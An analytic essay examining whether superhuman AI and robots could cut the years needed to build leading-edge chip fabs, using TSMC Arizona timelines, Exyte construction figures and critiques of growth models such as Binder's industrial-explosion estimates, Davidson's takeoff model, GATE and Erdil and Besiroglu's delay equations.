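# How far superhuman AI and robots could shorten the time it takes to build chip factories

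## What a leading-edge fab is and how its lead time is counted

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. Leading-edge fabs mass-produce chips with the newest generation of manufacturing technology, including the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, the largest manufacturer of chips designed by other firms), Samsung and Intel operate leading-edge fabs. A new one costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build and then bring to full output.

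People disagree about whether building a leading-edge fab would still take years in a world with superhuman AI. Some analyses of AI takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise in AI's abilities and economic effect, argue that such AI could use capable robots to build a fab in months. People who work in chip manufacturing tend to answer that much of the schedule would not get shorter, however clever the planner. The dispute matters because AI runs on chips. If AI can quickly build the factories that make its own hardware, growth in AI could speed up further growth, and governments that hope to steer AI by controlling the supply of chips would have less time to act.

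### How a fab makes chips

Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across in a leading-edge fab. Machines build the chips on it in layers, first the transistors (tiny electrical switches) and then the wiring that connects them. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a thin film of material and another coats it with a light-sensitive resist. In the next step, lithography, a third machine projects the layer's pattern onto the resist through a patterned plate called a mask. A developer then washes away part of the resist, an etching machine removes the film that the resist no longer covers, and the wafer is cleaned and measured before the next layer begins. Dozens of layers add up to hundreds or thousands of steps. One wafer takes months to pass through all of them, and this time is called the wafer cycle time.

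The industry calls each of these machines a tool. The best known is the EUV scanner, which prints the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes it. A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology, such as 3 nm or 2 nm. The number is a label, and no part of a "2 nm" transistor has to measure two nanometres. TSMC calls these two nodes N3 and N2, and its next one A14.

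Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It is hard to raise because small error rates compound over a long process. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, only 37% of the chips would survive. If each step ruined one in ten thousand, 90% would. Engineers improve yield in learning cycles, in which they run wafers, find out what failed, change the process and run more wafers.

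### The stages of a project

Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, gave figures for a modern fab in a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest. The cleanroom, where filters keep the air almost free of particles, can cover 40,000 square metres and hold 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections for power, gases, liquids and exhaust. Construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. The fab costs $20 billion or more, of which the building accounts for $4–6 billion and tools for most of the rest. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a smaller typical fab, with 1,200 tools and a cost of about $10 billion. Three of its four levels exist only to support the cleanroom.

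Every project passes through roughly the same stages.

| Stage | What happens | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Site, design and permits | The company picks a site with enough power and water, designs the plant and applies for permits | 6–13 months in Taiwan, 14–20 in the US |
| Structure | Builders lay foundations and raise a frame stiff enough to keep vibration away from the tools | With cleanroom and utilities, 13 months in Taiwan, 24 in the US |
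| Cleanroom and utilities | Crews seal the production floor, fit the air filters and bring in power, ultrapure water, gases and chemicals | Part of the same 13–24 months |
| Tool installation | Crews move the tools in and connect them | With the next two stages, 9–20 months |
| Qualification | Engineers test each tool, and then the tools together, against their specifications | Part of the same 9–20 months |
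| First wafers | Engineers send trial wafers through the whole process and correct what fails | 6–8 months from first trial wafers to volume output |
| Ramp | The company adds tools and raises output and yield to the planned level | 1–2 years |

The permit and construction durations come from Exyte, whose figures Tom's Hardware tabulates in *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The ramp figure comes from C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

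The evidence for the stages in between is thinner because it comes from only two fabs, both TSMC's in Arizona. The second fab's building was complete by January 2026, when TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) scheduled tool installation for that year. Crews were still installing tools in October, and volume output was due in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of that month's earnings call. The time from the first tools to volume output would therefore be between nine and twenty months.

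The rows of the table overlap, so adding them up overstates the total time. For instance, Exyte's count ends when the fab can start wafer production, and at least some tools must be in place by then.

### Three clocks for one fab

TSMC's first Arizona fab shows how much a quoted build time depends on where the count stops. Construction began in April 2021, according to a company fact sheet reproduced by a member of the industry forum SemiWiki. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) quotes Wei telling investors that the fab began running engineering (trial) wafers in April 2024, 36 months after the start of construction. TSMC says high-volume production followed in the fourth quarter of 2024, 42 to 44 months after construction began.

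The time to mature yield is harder to determine, because TSMC compares the fab with its Taiwanese plants and gives no percentage. Fortune reported in October 2024 that Arizona's yields had passed Taiwan's. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, called yield and quality "on par" in an interview cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Arizona Fab 21 is already making 4nm chips*, and in January 2026 Wei described yield or defect density as "almost equal to Taiwan". These people all had reasons to present the project well, but their accounts agree closely enough. Based on the earliest report, the fab reached mature yield about 42 months after groundbreaking, at or before the start of volume output.

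The Arizona fab is a favorable case because it opened with a 4 nm process that TSMC was already running in Taiwan, so its engineers could copy settings that others had spent years finding. A fab that opens with a new node has no existing settings to copy, and its yield may keep rising long after the first commercial wafers ship.

A definition of "mature yield" also has to specify the chip, because yield depends on the chip's size. In the simplest textbook model, where defects fall at random, yield equals e^(−AD), with A the area of the chip and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of one-square-centimetre chips work, compared with 45% of eight-square-centimetre chips, which are about the size of the largest AI processors. The same fab can therefore be ready for a maker of phone chips before it is ready for a maker of AI chips.

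Lead time should be counted from the decision to build, which comes well before groundbreaking. According to Exyte's figures, a US project spends at least 14 months on design and permits before construction starts. With those months included, a fab built at the Arizona pace would take nearly five years to go from decision to volume output.

The time a fab takes can correctly be given as anything from about a year and a half to seven years, depending on which stages are counted. In April 2026 Wei told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build, "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to ramp. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he gave a total of five to seven years, which also included developing a new node such as A14. His similar figures from January described a customer's product, which takes two to three years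 to design for an advanced node and another one to two to ramp up. Exyte's figure for Taiwan is 19 months, from the start of fab design to the point where wafer production can begin.

### Lead time and growth in output

Even a carefully stated lead time describes only one fab. It does not determine how many fabs a company builds at once or how fast total chip output grows.

Suppose an industry runs ten identical fabs, and each new one takes four years from decision to volume output. It starts two fabs in year 0 and doubles the number of starts each year.

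| Year | Fabs started | Fabs producing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | – | 12 |
| 5 | – | 16 |
| 6 | – | 24 |
| 7 | – | 40 |

Output stays flat for the first three years. It then quadruples between year 3 and year 7, growing by 20%, 33%, 50% and 67% in successive years, even though every fab takes at least four years. If the lead time were one year and fabs were started on the same schedule, output would grow just as fast, but the industry would reach 40 fabs in year 4, three years sooner.

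This example depends on having enough builders and tools, especially EUV scanners, to start many fabs at once. It also depends on someone planning the starts in advance. If the industry instead needs chips from finished fabs, or robots controlled by those chips, before it can start more fabs, a long lead time both delays growth and lowers its rate.

TSMC is already building many fabs in parallel. Wei said in July 2026 that the company was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years (packaging plants assemble finished chips and do not process new wafers the way leading-edge fabs do). By October he counted nearly 25 projects worldwide, 张 reports. Yet TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the same call.

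Capacity at the newest node grows much faster than total capacity. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* puts the growth of 2 nm-class capacity at 70% a year through 2028, though this figure is tentative because it comes from a blog account of a TSMC symposium. The two rates are compatible because a new node starts from almost nothing, while the total includes every older line. A growth rate for chip output therefore needs to specify whether it counts all wafers, leading-edge wafers or computing power. Revenue, which TSMC expected to rise by about 44% in 2026, is a poor substitute for any of these because it also depends on prices and the mix of products.

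TSMC's budget shows the construction lag, the delay between investing and producing. According to the market research firm TrendForce, Wei expected the capital spending planned for 2026 to add little to output that year and only marginally to output in 2027. In the meantime, TSMC is seeking extra wafers from its existing plants by raising productivity and converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work, so total output can rise for a while without a new fab.

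### Four assumptions about AI

Forecasts of how far AI could shorten these schedules often differ more in the AI they assume than in their claims about fabs. Four assumptions about AI cover most of the range.

1. AI does all digital work. It designs the plant, plans the logistics, writes the permit applications and analyses the data from every wafer, while people do the physical work much as they do now.
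2. AI directs human labour. People still do the physical work, but under detailed guidance from AI in real time, so that a novice can carry out tasks that now call for years of experience.
3. Full automation with today's physical technology. AI and robots do all the cognitive and physical work, including the making of more robots. The tools, materials and chip processes are still the ones that exist now.
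4. Full automation with new physical technology. AI and robots do all the work and have also developed new kinds of tools, building materials or chips.

The choice matters a lot for Exyte's typical US project, which takes 38 months, including 14 before construction. AI that does all digital work could shorten those 14 months, although officials would still approve permits at their own pace. Eliminating them entirely would leave 24 months of construction, a saving of a little over a third.

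AI-directed human labour could also shorten the 24 months. Blaschitz attributes much of Taiwan's speed to experience, saying that builders there can work from drawings with half the detail a Western crew would need because they do the same job every day. Real-time guidance from AI might make up for some of the experience a crew in Arizona lacks. Construction in Taiwan takes 13 months, which gives an idea of how much time this could save, though part of the gap comes from crews there working around the clock.

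Full automation with today's technology could in principle shorten the schedule to less than 13 months, but not below its time floors. A time floor is the shortest time a step can take with a given technology, however much labour and planning go into it. Lowering the floors requires new physical technology, so a forecast that relies on lower floors has to include time to invent and test it. The claim that AI could build a fab "in months" may be reasonable under full automation but unrealistic if AI is confined to digital work, so it is hard to assess unless its author states how much automation they assume and which milestone they mean.

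## The argument that automated labour could build fabs in months

The idea that AI could build a fab in months rests on a more general argument about industry. Industry can make more machines, materials and buildings but not more workers, so the supply of labour limits its output. Capable AI and robots would remove that limit, because chips and robots are themselves manufactured goods. Machines could then build more machines, and the total stock could double in about a year or less. Fabs are part of that stock, so their number would grow at roughly the same rate.

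The reasoning about labour has academic support. Trammell and Korinek's (2023) review of the economic literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then replicate themselves. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that this growth would be limited by "weak links", which are essential tasks that improve slowly and so hold back output however cheap everything else becomes. The claim about fabs therefore depends on whether making chips is a weak link.

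### Cheap workers

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calls labour "the critical brake on physical production". He points out that a company gains little from a new factory if it cannot find people to run it. The economy therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most investment only replaces worn-out capital. If industry could build robots to do the work, far more of its output could go into new capacity.

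Binder expects those workers to be cheap. He supposes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who earns $30 an hour. Running around the clock, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The six-week figure depends on mass production. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Part 1 of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), and a $200,000 robot would take about nine months to pay for itself.

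The process could start before many robots exist. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described how AI could first direct human workers. Workers with no training would wear a headset and a smartphone, and an AI that understood the whole job would guide their movements. They would convert the car industry, which makes more than 60 million cars a year, to making robots. Shulman estimated that the same mass of machinery would make a billion human-sized robots a year. That is about right if a car weighs 1.5 tonnes, since each robot would then weigh 90 kilograms. He added that American industry took several years to convert to military production in the Second World War, though without AI to manage it.

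Shulman then considers how fast robots and factories could reproduce. He expects a robot to earn back its cost within months. Recovering the cost of the factory is harder, because owners normally spread it over about ten years. Recovering it in one year would raise the capital cost of each robot about tenfold. Shulman thinks cheaper labour and larger scale would offset this increase, and he estimates a doubling time of months.

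He also applies the point about scale to chips. Many of ASML's suppliers make exotic parts that nobody else buys. If the industry made 10 or 100 times as many chips at the current node, those suppliers could move to mass production, and chips might become ten times cheaper. This is a good reason to expect lower costs, but it does not show that anyone could finish a fab sooner, because the suppliers would first have to expand.

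### Two ways to reach a doubling time of one year

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar explain their arithmetic in more detail in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They estimate how long robots and other productive machinery would take to double in number, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

Davidson and Hadshar's first method compares the value of manufacturing capital with what it produces in a year. They write that US manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures should be in trillions, since $5.4 billion would buy only about a quarter of one leading-edge fab, but the ratio is the same. At that rate, manufacturing takes about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6) to produce as much value as its capital is worth. They think superhuman management could shorten this by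 a factor of two to four, and they settle on roughly one year or less.

This method leaves out the time it takes to build a factory. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that complex factories often take more than a year, but they treat this as a small correction because, they say, people have built very ambitious factories in under a year when they really tried. They give no examples, and a quickly built car plant or warehouse would be weak evidence that a fab could be built as quickly.

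The second method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen this estimate for two reasons.

- **Factories would have to pay for themselves sooner.** Today's robot prices include only a small share of the cost of the factory, spread over perhaps ten years. If robots double every year, that part of the cost rises tenfold, as in Shulman's estimate. If they double every two years, it rises fivefold, but by then each robot has earned $480,000, nearly five times its price.
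- **Building faster costs more.** A new factory now takes one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar say that doubling the robot population in five months would mean building factories in weeks, a 50-fold speedup. They expect this to be very expensive and probably to require significant technological progress.

With these corrections, the doubling time becomes one to two years. They then assume that half the cost of making a robot pays for human cognitive work, which AI would do almost for free. This brings the estimate back to about a year or less. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

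The warning about a 50-fold speedup applies even more strongly to fabs. Such a speedup would cut Exyte's typical 38-month US project to 23 days, less time than a single wafer now spends in production. A doubling time of one year does not require so large a speedup, but it also does not imply that a fab could be built in weeks.

The appendix to Forethought's note ends with a looser estimate of "a few years" for the first doublings. Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be much faster, eventually taking days or weeks, as robots become cheaper to make and technology improves. The first fabs that robots build would use the technology available at the time, so those later speeds have little bearing on them.

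### Growth in a whole industrial economy

Binder also accounts for the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on, which a ratio for manufacturing alone leaves out. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Making machinery takes steel, for example, and making steel takes ore, electricity and more machinery. He adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. He can then calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it produced, which is called the von Neumann growth rate.

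Binder's calculation uses 398 of the 402 industries in the 2017 tables. The table below gives his results for plants that run day and night with realistic stops for maintenance. Each row adds a cost to the row above.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
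| Construction lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output going to consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The construction lags in the fourth row are one month for equipment and six months for structures. Binder bases the six-month figure partly on Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build. Most factories take one to two years, but he thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months. He also notes that builders spend money throughout a project, so the average delay between spending a dollar and putting it to use is only about half the construction time.

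Longer lags slow growth less than one might expect. With two years for structures and six months for equipment, Binder still calculates a growth rate of 0.46 per year, a doubling time of 1.5 years, if mining and energy costs stay as they are. The cost of robots and chips matters more than he suggests in his article, where he writes that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth. In Part 1, making robots ten times as expensive and increasing the need for computing tenfold lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

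Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time. Binder assumes that industry could change its methods by doing without offices and drivers' cabs, building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and going back to older techniques that use more labour and less equipment. Some of the inputs are poorly supported. For instance, the AI model Claude estimated how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of machine, without any measurements to support its figures.

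All these rates describe an economy already reorganised around making machinery. Starting from today's economy, Binder finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He also assumes full automation from the start. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Vasco Grilo (2026) fairly objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

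### How a construction lag slows growth

Binder also gives a simple formula for the effect of a lag. Suppose each unit of capital makes k units of new capital a year, and each new unit enters service L years after it is made. The capital entering service today was made L years ago, by the smaller stock that existed then. If K(t) is the capital in service at time t, then

dK/dt = k·K(t − L)

If capital grows exponentially at a rate g, then K(t) is proportional to e^(gt). Substituting this into the equation and cancelling e^(gt) from both sides gives

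g = k·e^(−gL)

The unknown g appears on both sides, so the equation has to be solved numerically. The doubling time is then 0.693 ÷ g. The table below illustrates the formula and is not a forecast. It ignores wear and assumes that the economy reinvests everything.

| Lag (L) | Doubling time if k = 2 | Doubling time if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 years | 0.17 years |
| 6 months | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
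| 1 year | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 2 years | 1.15 years | 0.9 years |
| 4 years | 1.7 years | 1.35 years |

A value of k = 2 is already optimistic. Forethought's manufacturing figures give 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or about 0.5, and productivity would have to rise fourfold to bring that to nearly 2.

With a four-year lag, capital still doubles every 1.7 years because many projects are under way at once. But the lag reduces the benefit of better machines. Doubling k halves the doubling time when there is no lag, but shortens it by only about a quarter when the lag is two years.

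The formula describes an economy that already has a steady stream of projects at every stage. An industry that is only starting to build, like the ten-fab industry in the earlier example, must wait the full L years for new capacity.

### Whether a fab is an average factory

The argument is weakest in its last step, from industry in general to fabs. None of these estimates works out how long a fab would take to build. Shulman, Davidson and Hadshar reason about factories in general, and Binder assumes the construction times in his calculation. A short doubling time for the whole economy would not show that those times are right for fabs.

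Binder's data are too coarse to settle the matter. He takes the amount of capital per dollar of output from about 70 broad industries, so fabs get the same figure as plants that assemble computers or make instruments. In Part 1 he gives every factory building the same construction time. He also treats the US as a closed economy, which in effect assumes that American machinery makers could produce the EUV scanners that chipmakers buy from ASML. His tables date from 2017, before any chipmaker used those scanners in volume production.

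Part 3 models fabs more carefully. Binder sets the wafer cycle time at 90 days and assumes AI could cut it to a third of that. He adds a separate delay for commissioning fabs, which he also cuts to about a third, and he lists the time a fab needs to raise its yield among the delays that have a physical minimum. Giving each industry its own lags hardly changes the growth rate, which is 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 when all structures share one lag and all equipment shares another.

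That stability is weak evidence about fabs, because they make up such a small part of industrial capital that even a large error in their build time would barely change the total. Binder also leaves out the time buyers wait for machines on order, because a backlog reflects demand rather than how long a machine takes to make. This is reasonable for an economy whose suppliers have already expanded, but a company that wants to open a fab soon still has to wait for its machines.

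One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling leading-edge chip production could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chipmaking needs too small a share of the capital to hold back growth, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by building more. But he said he had not looked into it in detail and that a bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector".

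If a long lead time leaves capital idle for L years in an economy growing at a rate g, the lost growth multiplies the capital's cost by e^(gL). At Binder's rate of 0.59, a six-month wait multiplies the cost by 1.3, a two-year wait by about 3 and a four-year wait by about 11. The average wait for a fab would be well below its full lead time, because the tools account for most of the cost and arrive late in the project. If fabs are a small part of the economy's capital, the economy could afford to pay three times as much for them, and Binder's answer holds.

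The argument holds only if extra money and labour can produce more fabs. Binder has a good reply to the worry that some jobs will resist automation: if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This reply does not work for a shortage of machines, because freed workers cannot replace an EUV scanner. If the supply of scanners grew slowly, leading-edge chips would be the kind of weak link that Jones and Tonetti describe. Another commenter suggested that chips made on older nodes would be much easier to scale up, but this would help only if AI and robots could run well enough on them.

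Opinions vary widely. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post by someone who works on yield in a fab, accepts that AI might do engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster, but still forecasts that growth in leading-edge production will rise only from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%. Output would then double in a little over four years, compared with about five now and about one in Binder's automated economy.

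## How growth and takeoff models represent the time to build fabs

Economists and forecasters have built several quantitative models of how AI could speed up growth, but none describes a fab in any detail. Each represents construction time with one or two numbers, such as an extra cost for expanding quickly, a growth rate for chip production or an average delay on investment. Most of these numbers come from today's industry, and in some models they stay fixed however capable AI becomes.

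### GATE: paying more to grow faster

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which society invests in computing hardware, uses it to automate work, and reinvests part of the extra output. It contains no fabs. Money turns into computing power immediately, but the price rises steeply if the stock of compute grows quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, justifies this with the long lead times of fabs and a supply chain that is hard to expand. The cost of new compute in a given year is

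I_Q = Q ÷ (χ·a·H) × [(a·I_q·H ÷ Q + 1)^χ − 1]

- **Q** is the existing stock of compute, in operations per year.
- **H** is the compute that a dollar buys at the base price, which is the price when nobody is in a hurry.
- **I_q** is the value of the new hardware at the base price, and **I_Q** is what it actually costs.
- **χ** sets how steeply costs rise. The default is 4, with a range of 3 to 5.
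- **a** is the adjustment timescale. The default is two years, with a range of one to four.

The two-year timescale comes from VerWey's data on 635 fab projects, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. Epoch AI chose the exponent by judgement. It uses 2 for ordinary capital and assumes that compute is substantially harder to expand.

The formula is easier to read as a multiplier on the base price. Let x be the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, so that x = I_q·H ÷ Q. Then I_q = x·Q ÷ H, and dividing the cost by this gives

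I_Q ÷ I_q = [(a·x + 1)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ·a·x)

With the default values and x = 1, this is (3⁴ − 1) ÷ 8, or 10. The table below gives the multiplier for other cases, all with an exponent of 4. The doubling times account for wear, which in GATE removes 30% of the stock a year. The six-month timescale is below Epoch AI's range, but it shows roughly what building fabs "in months" would mean in this model.

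| Compute added per year (x) | Doubling time of the stock | Multiplier if a = 6 months | Multiplier if a = 2 years | Multiplier if a = 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 years | 1.4 | 3.75 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 year | 2 | 10 | 39 |
| 2 | 5 months | 3.75 | 39 | 205 |

The timescale therefore matters a great deal. A budget that doubles the stock in a year at the default setting would double it in about four months if the timescale were six months. Raising the exponent from 3 to 5 also increases the multiplier from 4.3 to 24, at x = 1 and a two-year timescale.

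One worked example in GATE's appendix assumes that a year's spending equals the whole stock, with a one-year timescale and an exponent of 2. The equation gives a loss to adjustment costs of about 27%, but the appendix gives the loss as around 70%, which is probably the share that isn't lost.

AI does not shorten the timescale inside the model, because a and χ stay constant. As AI automates more work, society has more money to spend on compute, and research increases the computing power each dollar buys. A user who thinks robots could build fabs faster has to change a and χ by hand. Epoch AI suggests doing something similar to represent a breakthrough in chip fabrication.

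A rising price is also an imperfect substitute for a delay. In the first year of a boom, it limits growth too little, because enough money buys any amount of compute immediately in the model, while in reality no sum could buy chips from a fab that does not exist yet. In later years, it may limit growth too much. The ten-fab industry described earlier could grow by 67% in a year despite a four-year lead time because it had planned its projects in advance. In GATE, planning ahead brings no such benefit, and the price penalty applies every year. Even replacing the 30% of hardware that wears out costs 2.3 times the base price.

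The penalty also depends on how much compute is added, regardless of how many chips that takes. If a better design doubled every chip's performance, existing fabs could supply twice as much new compute without expanding, but the multiplier would rise as if they had expanded. Epoch AI acknowledges that limits on advanced chip manufacturing could constrain compute in ways its cost formula does not fully capture.

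### Davidson's model: a growth rate for chips

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, had already addressed chip supply in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). He estimates that it would take about three years to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

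In Davidson's model, governments and companies at some point "wake up" to AI's economic potential and start investing as fast as they can. After that, how fast the industry can expand limits the supply of chips, because buyers would pay almost any price. He estimates that the number of chips would grow at about 22% a year, and would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. These rates are continuous, so 22% means about 25% more chips after a year and a doubling time of 3.2 years.

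The 22% is the average of three rough comparisons:

- **TSMC's revenue** had grown by 14–29% a year, depending on the period. Davidson takes 15–30% as a guide.
- **Munitions production** in the Second World War mostly grew by 20–45% a year. He lowers this to 20–30%, because countries could refit existing factories to make munitions but could not do so for leading-edge chips.
- **Fabs** take two to five years to build. If the number of fabs doubled in that time, growth would be 14–35% a year. Davidson considers this assumption aggressive and uses 10–25%.

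The third comparison treats a fab's build time as the doubling time for all fabs, as though each existing fab could help build exactly one more. In the lag formula from the previous section, the build time equals the doubling time only if each unit of capital makes 1.39 ÷ L new units a year, or about 0.7 with a two-year lag. Davidson accurately describes his inputs as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

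An error in the 22% would only modestly affect early progress, because the number of chips is only one source of growth. Davidson also expects developers to devote a larger share of the world's chips to the largest training run, which adds about 75% a year at first. Better chips add roughly 25% at their recent pace, and better software adds 31%. The number of chips therefore accounts for about a seventh of the total at first, and a little over a quarter once the largest training run cannot take a bigger share.

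The growth rate matters more for how many AIs could run afterwards. Over five years, growth of 10% a year would multiply the number of chips by 1.6, growth of 22% by 3 and growth of 40% by 7.4. But TSMC's first Arizona plant took nearly five years to go from decision to volume output, and a three-year takeoff would be over before a US fab begun at its start and built at that pace reached volume output. Unless AI shortened that time, most of the chips available during the takeoff would come from fabs that companies had already decided to build.

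Davidson does allow for AI speeding up chip production. He estimates that this effect becomes significant relative to rising human investment once AI has automated about 45% of cognitive tasks. By the time AI can do all cognitive work, he thinks chip quality, software and spending on chips could each double in months or less, though this leaves out some bottlenecks, which he treats separately. For example, unlimited cognitive labour would raise economic output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed.

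Doubling chip capacity in months is very hard if fabs still take years to build. With a two-year lag, doubling every six months would require each unit of capacity to lead to 22 new units a year. With a six-month lag, it would require just under three. The fastest doubling times in Davidson's model therefore depend on much shorter lead times, even though he used current lead times to estimate how fast growth would start.

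A separate setting in the model's web version covers the delay between designing a better chip and releasing it. The default is one year, an average over improvements that need new fabs and those that do not. The cautious value is 2.5 years, the time to build a new fab, and the most optimistic is zero, for designs that existing production lines can make immediately. The delay does not include the further months or years before the new chips make up a large share of the world's computing power. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* studies part of this delay, from finished design to mass production on existing nodes, because it affects how quickly better chips can help AI develop still better ones.

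### Erdil and Besiroglu: a delay on all investment

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked whether AI that can replace human workers would make the world economy grow by at least 30% a year. They put the chance at about even if such AI arrives this century. One of their arguments is that companies could produce AI workers by buying more computing hardware, and they claim this argument holds even if investment is substantially delayed.

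To test the claim, they suppose that the investment taking effect today, I, is an average of past spending in which recent spending counts most:

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = (sY − I) ÷ D

Y = A·K

K is the capital stock, Y is output, s is the share of output that society saves, and A is the yearly output per dollar of capital. D is the average delay. (Erdil and Besiroglu write the equations with 1 ÷ D, which they call η.) Without a delay, the economy would grow at the rate A·s. With a delay, substituting steady growth at a rate g into the equations gives

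g × (1 + g·D) = A·s

As in Binder's formula, a given delay costs a fast-growing economy more.

| Yearly growth without a delay | With a 1-year delay | With a 2-year delay | With a 4-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 21% | 18% |
| 100% | 62% | 50% | 39% |
| 300% | 130% | 100% | 75% |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that delays have little effect unless they are much longer than 18 months. They think the real delay is probably a few years, which could cut growth to roughly 60% of its original rate. They consider this reduction small compared with the uncertainty in their other numbers.

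The 18-month threshold appears to be a mistake. It comes from setting A to 2/3 a year, but the paper's estimate that the hardware to replace one worker costs $15,000 gives about 1.5 a year, the inverse of 2/3. The threshold would then be eight months.

Their broader claim still holds, but by a smaller margin. At a saving rate of 20%, A = 1.5 gives growth of 30%, just enough to count as explosive. A two-year delay lowers that to 21%. To get back to 30%, society would have to save 32% of its output, which is high for a Western country but within the range East Asian economies have reached.

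A fab also slows growth more than this average delay does, because it produces nothing until it opens, while in the equations some of each dollar starts producing almost at once. The difference is small when growth is slow and larger when it is fast. For example, an economy that would grow by 300% a year without a delay grows by 100% with an average delay of two years, but by only 72% if every investment takes exactly two years.

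The cost of compute may be a bigger problem than the delay. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the best strategy puts 70% of investment into AI workers, mostly chips and the electricity to run them. Binder could argue that long lead times didn't matter much because chipmaking was such a small part of the economy, but that argument does not apply to an economy that invests mainly in chips. Erdil and Besiroglu also hold the price of compute constant and acknowledge that they ignore how demand affects it.

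Combining their calculation with *GATE*'s formula shows roughly how much this could matter. If the stock of compute grows by 30% a year and the 30% that wears out is also replaced, x is 0.6, and *GATE*'s default settings multiply the price by 4.7. The hardware for one AI worker would then cost about $70,000, and the saving rate needed for explosive growth would rise from 20% to nearly 60%. Falling hardware prices could offset this in five to six years if they halve every 2.5 years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite.

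### The AI Futures Project: forecasts from the supply chain

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has AI automating AI research within a few years. Its *Compute Forecast* starts from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. It projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year. The stock would grow about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips.

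Much of this growth does not require new fabs. A chart on AI 2027's *Research* page gives yearly growth for three inputs: high-bandwidth memory, wafers and packaging. Production of two of them grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, while AI's share stays the same. Production of the third grows by a factor of only 1.1, but AI's share of it grows by a factor of 1.5. The third is most likely wafers, since fabs already make many of them for phones and computers. Better chip designs would account for much of the remaining growth.

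AI chip production can grow only so far by taking over existing production. If AI used a fifth of the suitable wafers and its share grew by 50% each year, it would be using all of them after four years. From then on, growth in the number of AI chips would depend on new capacity.

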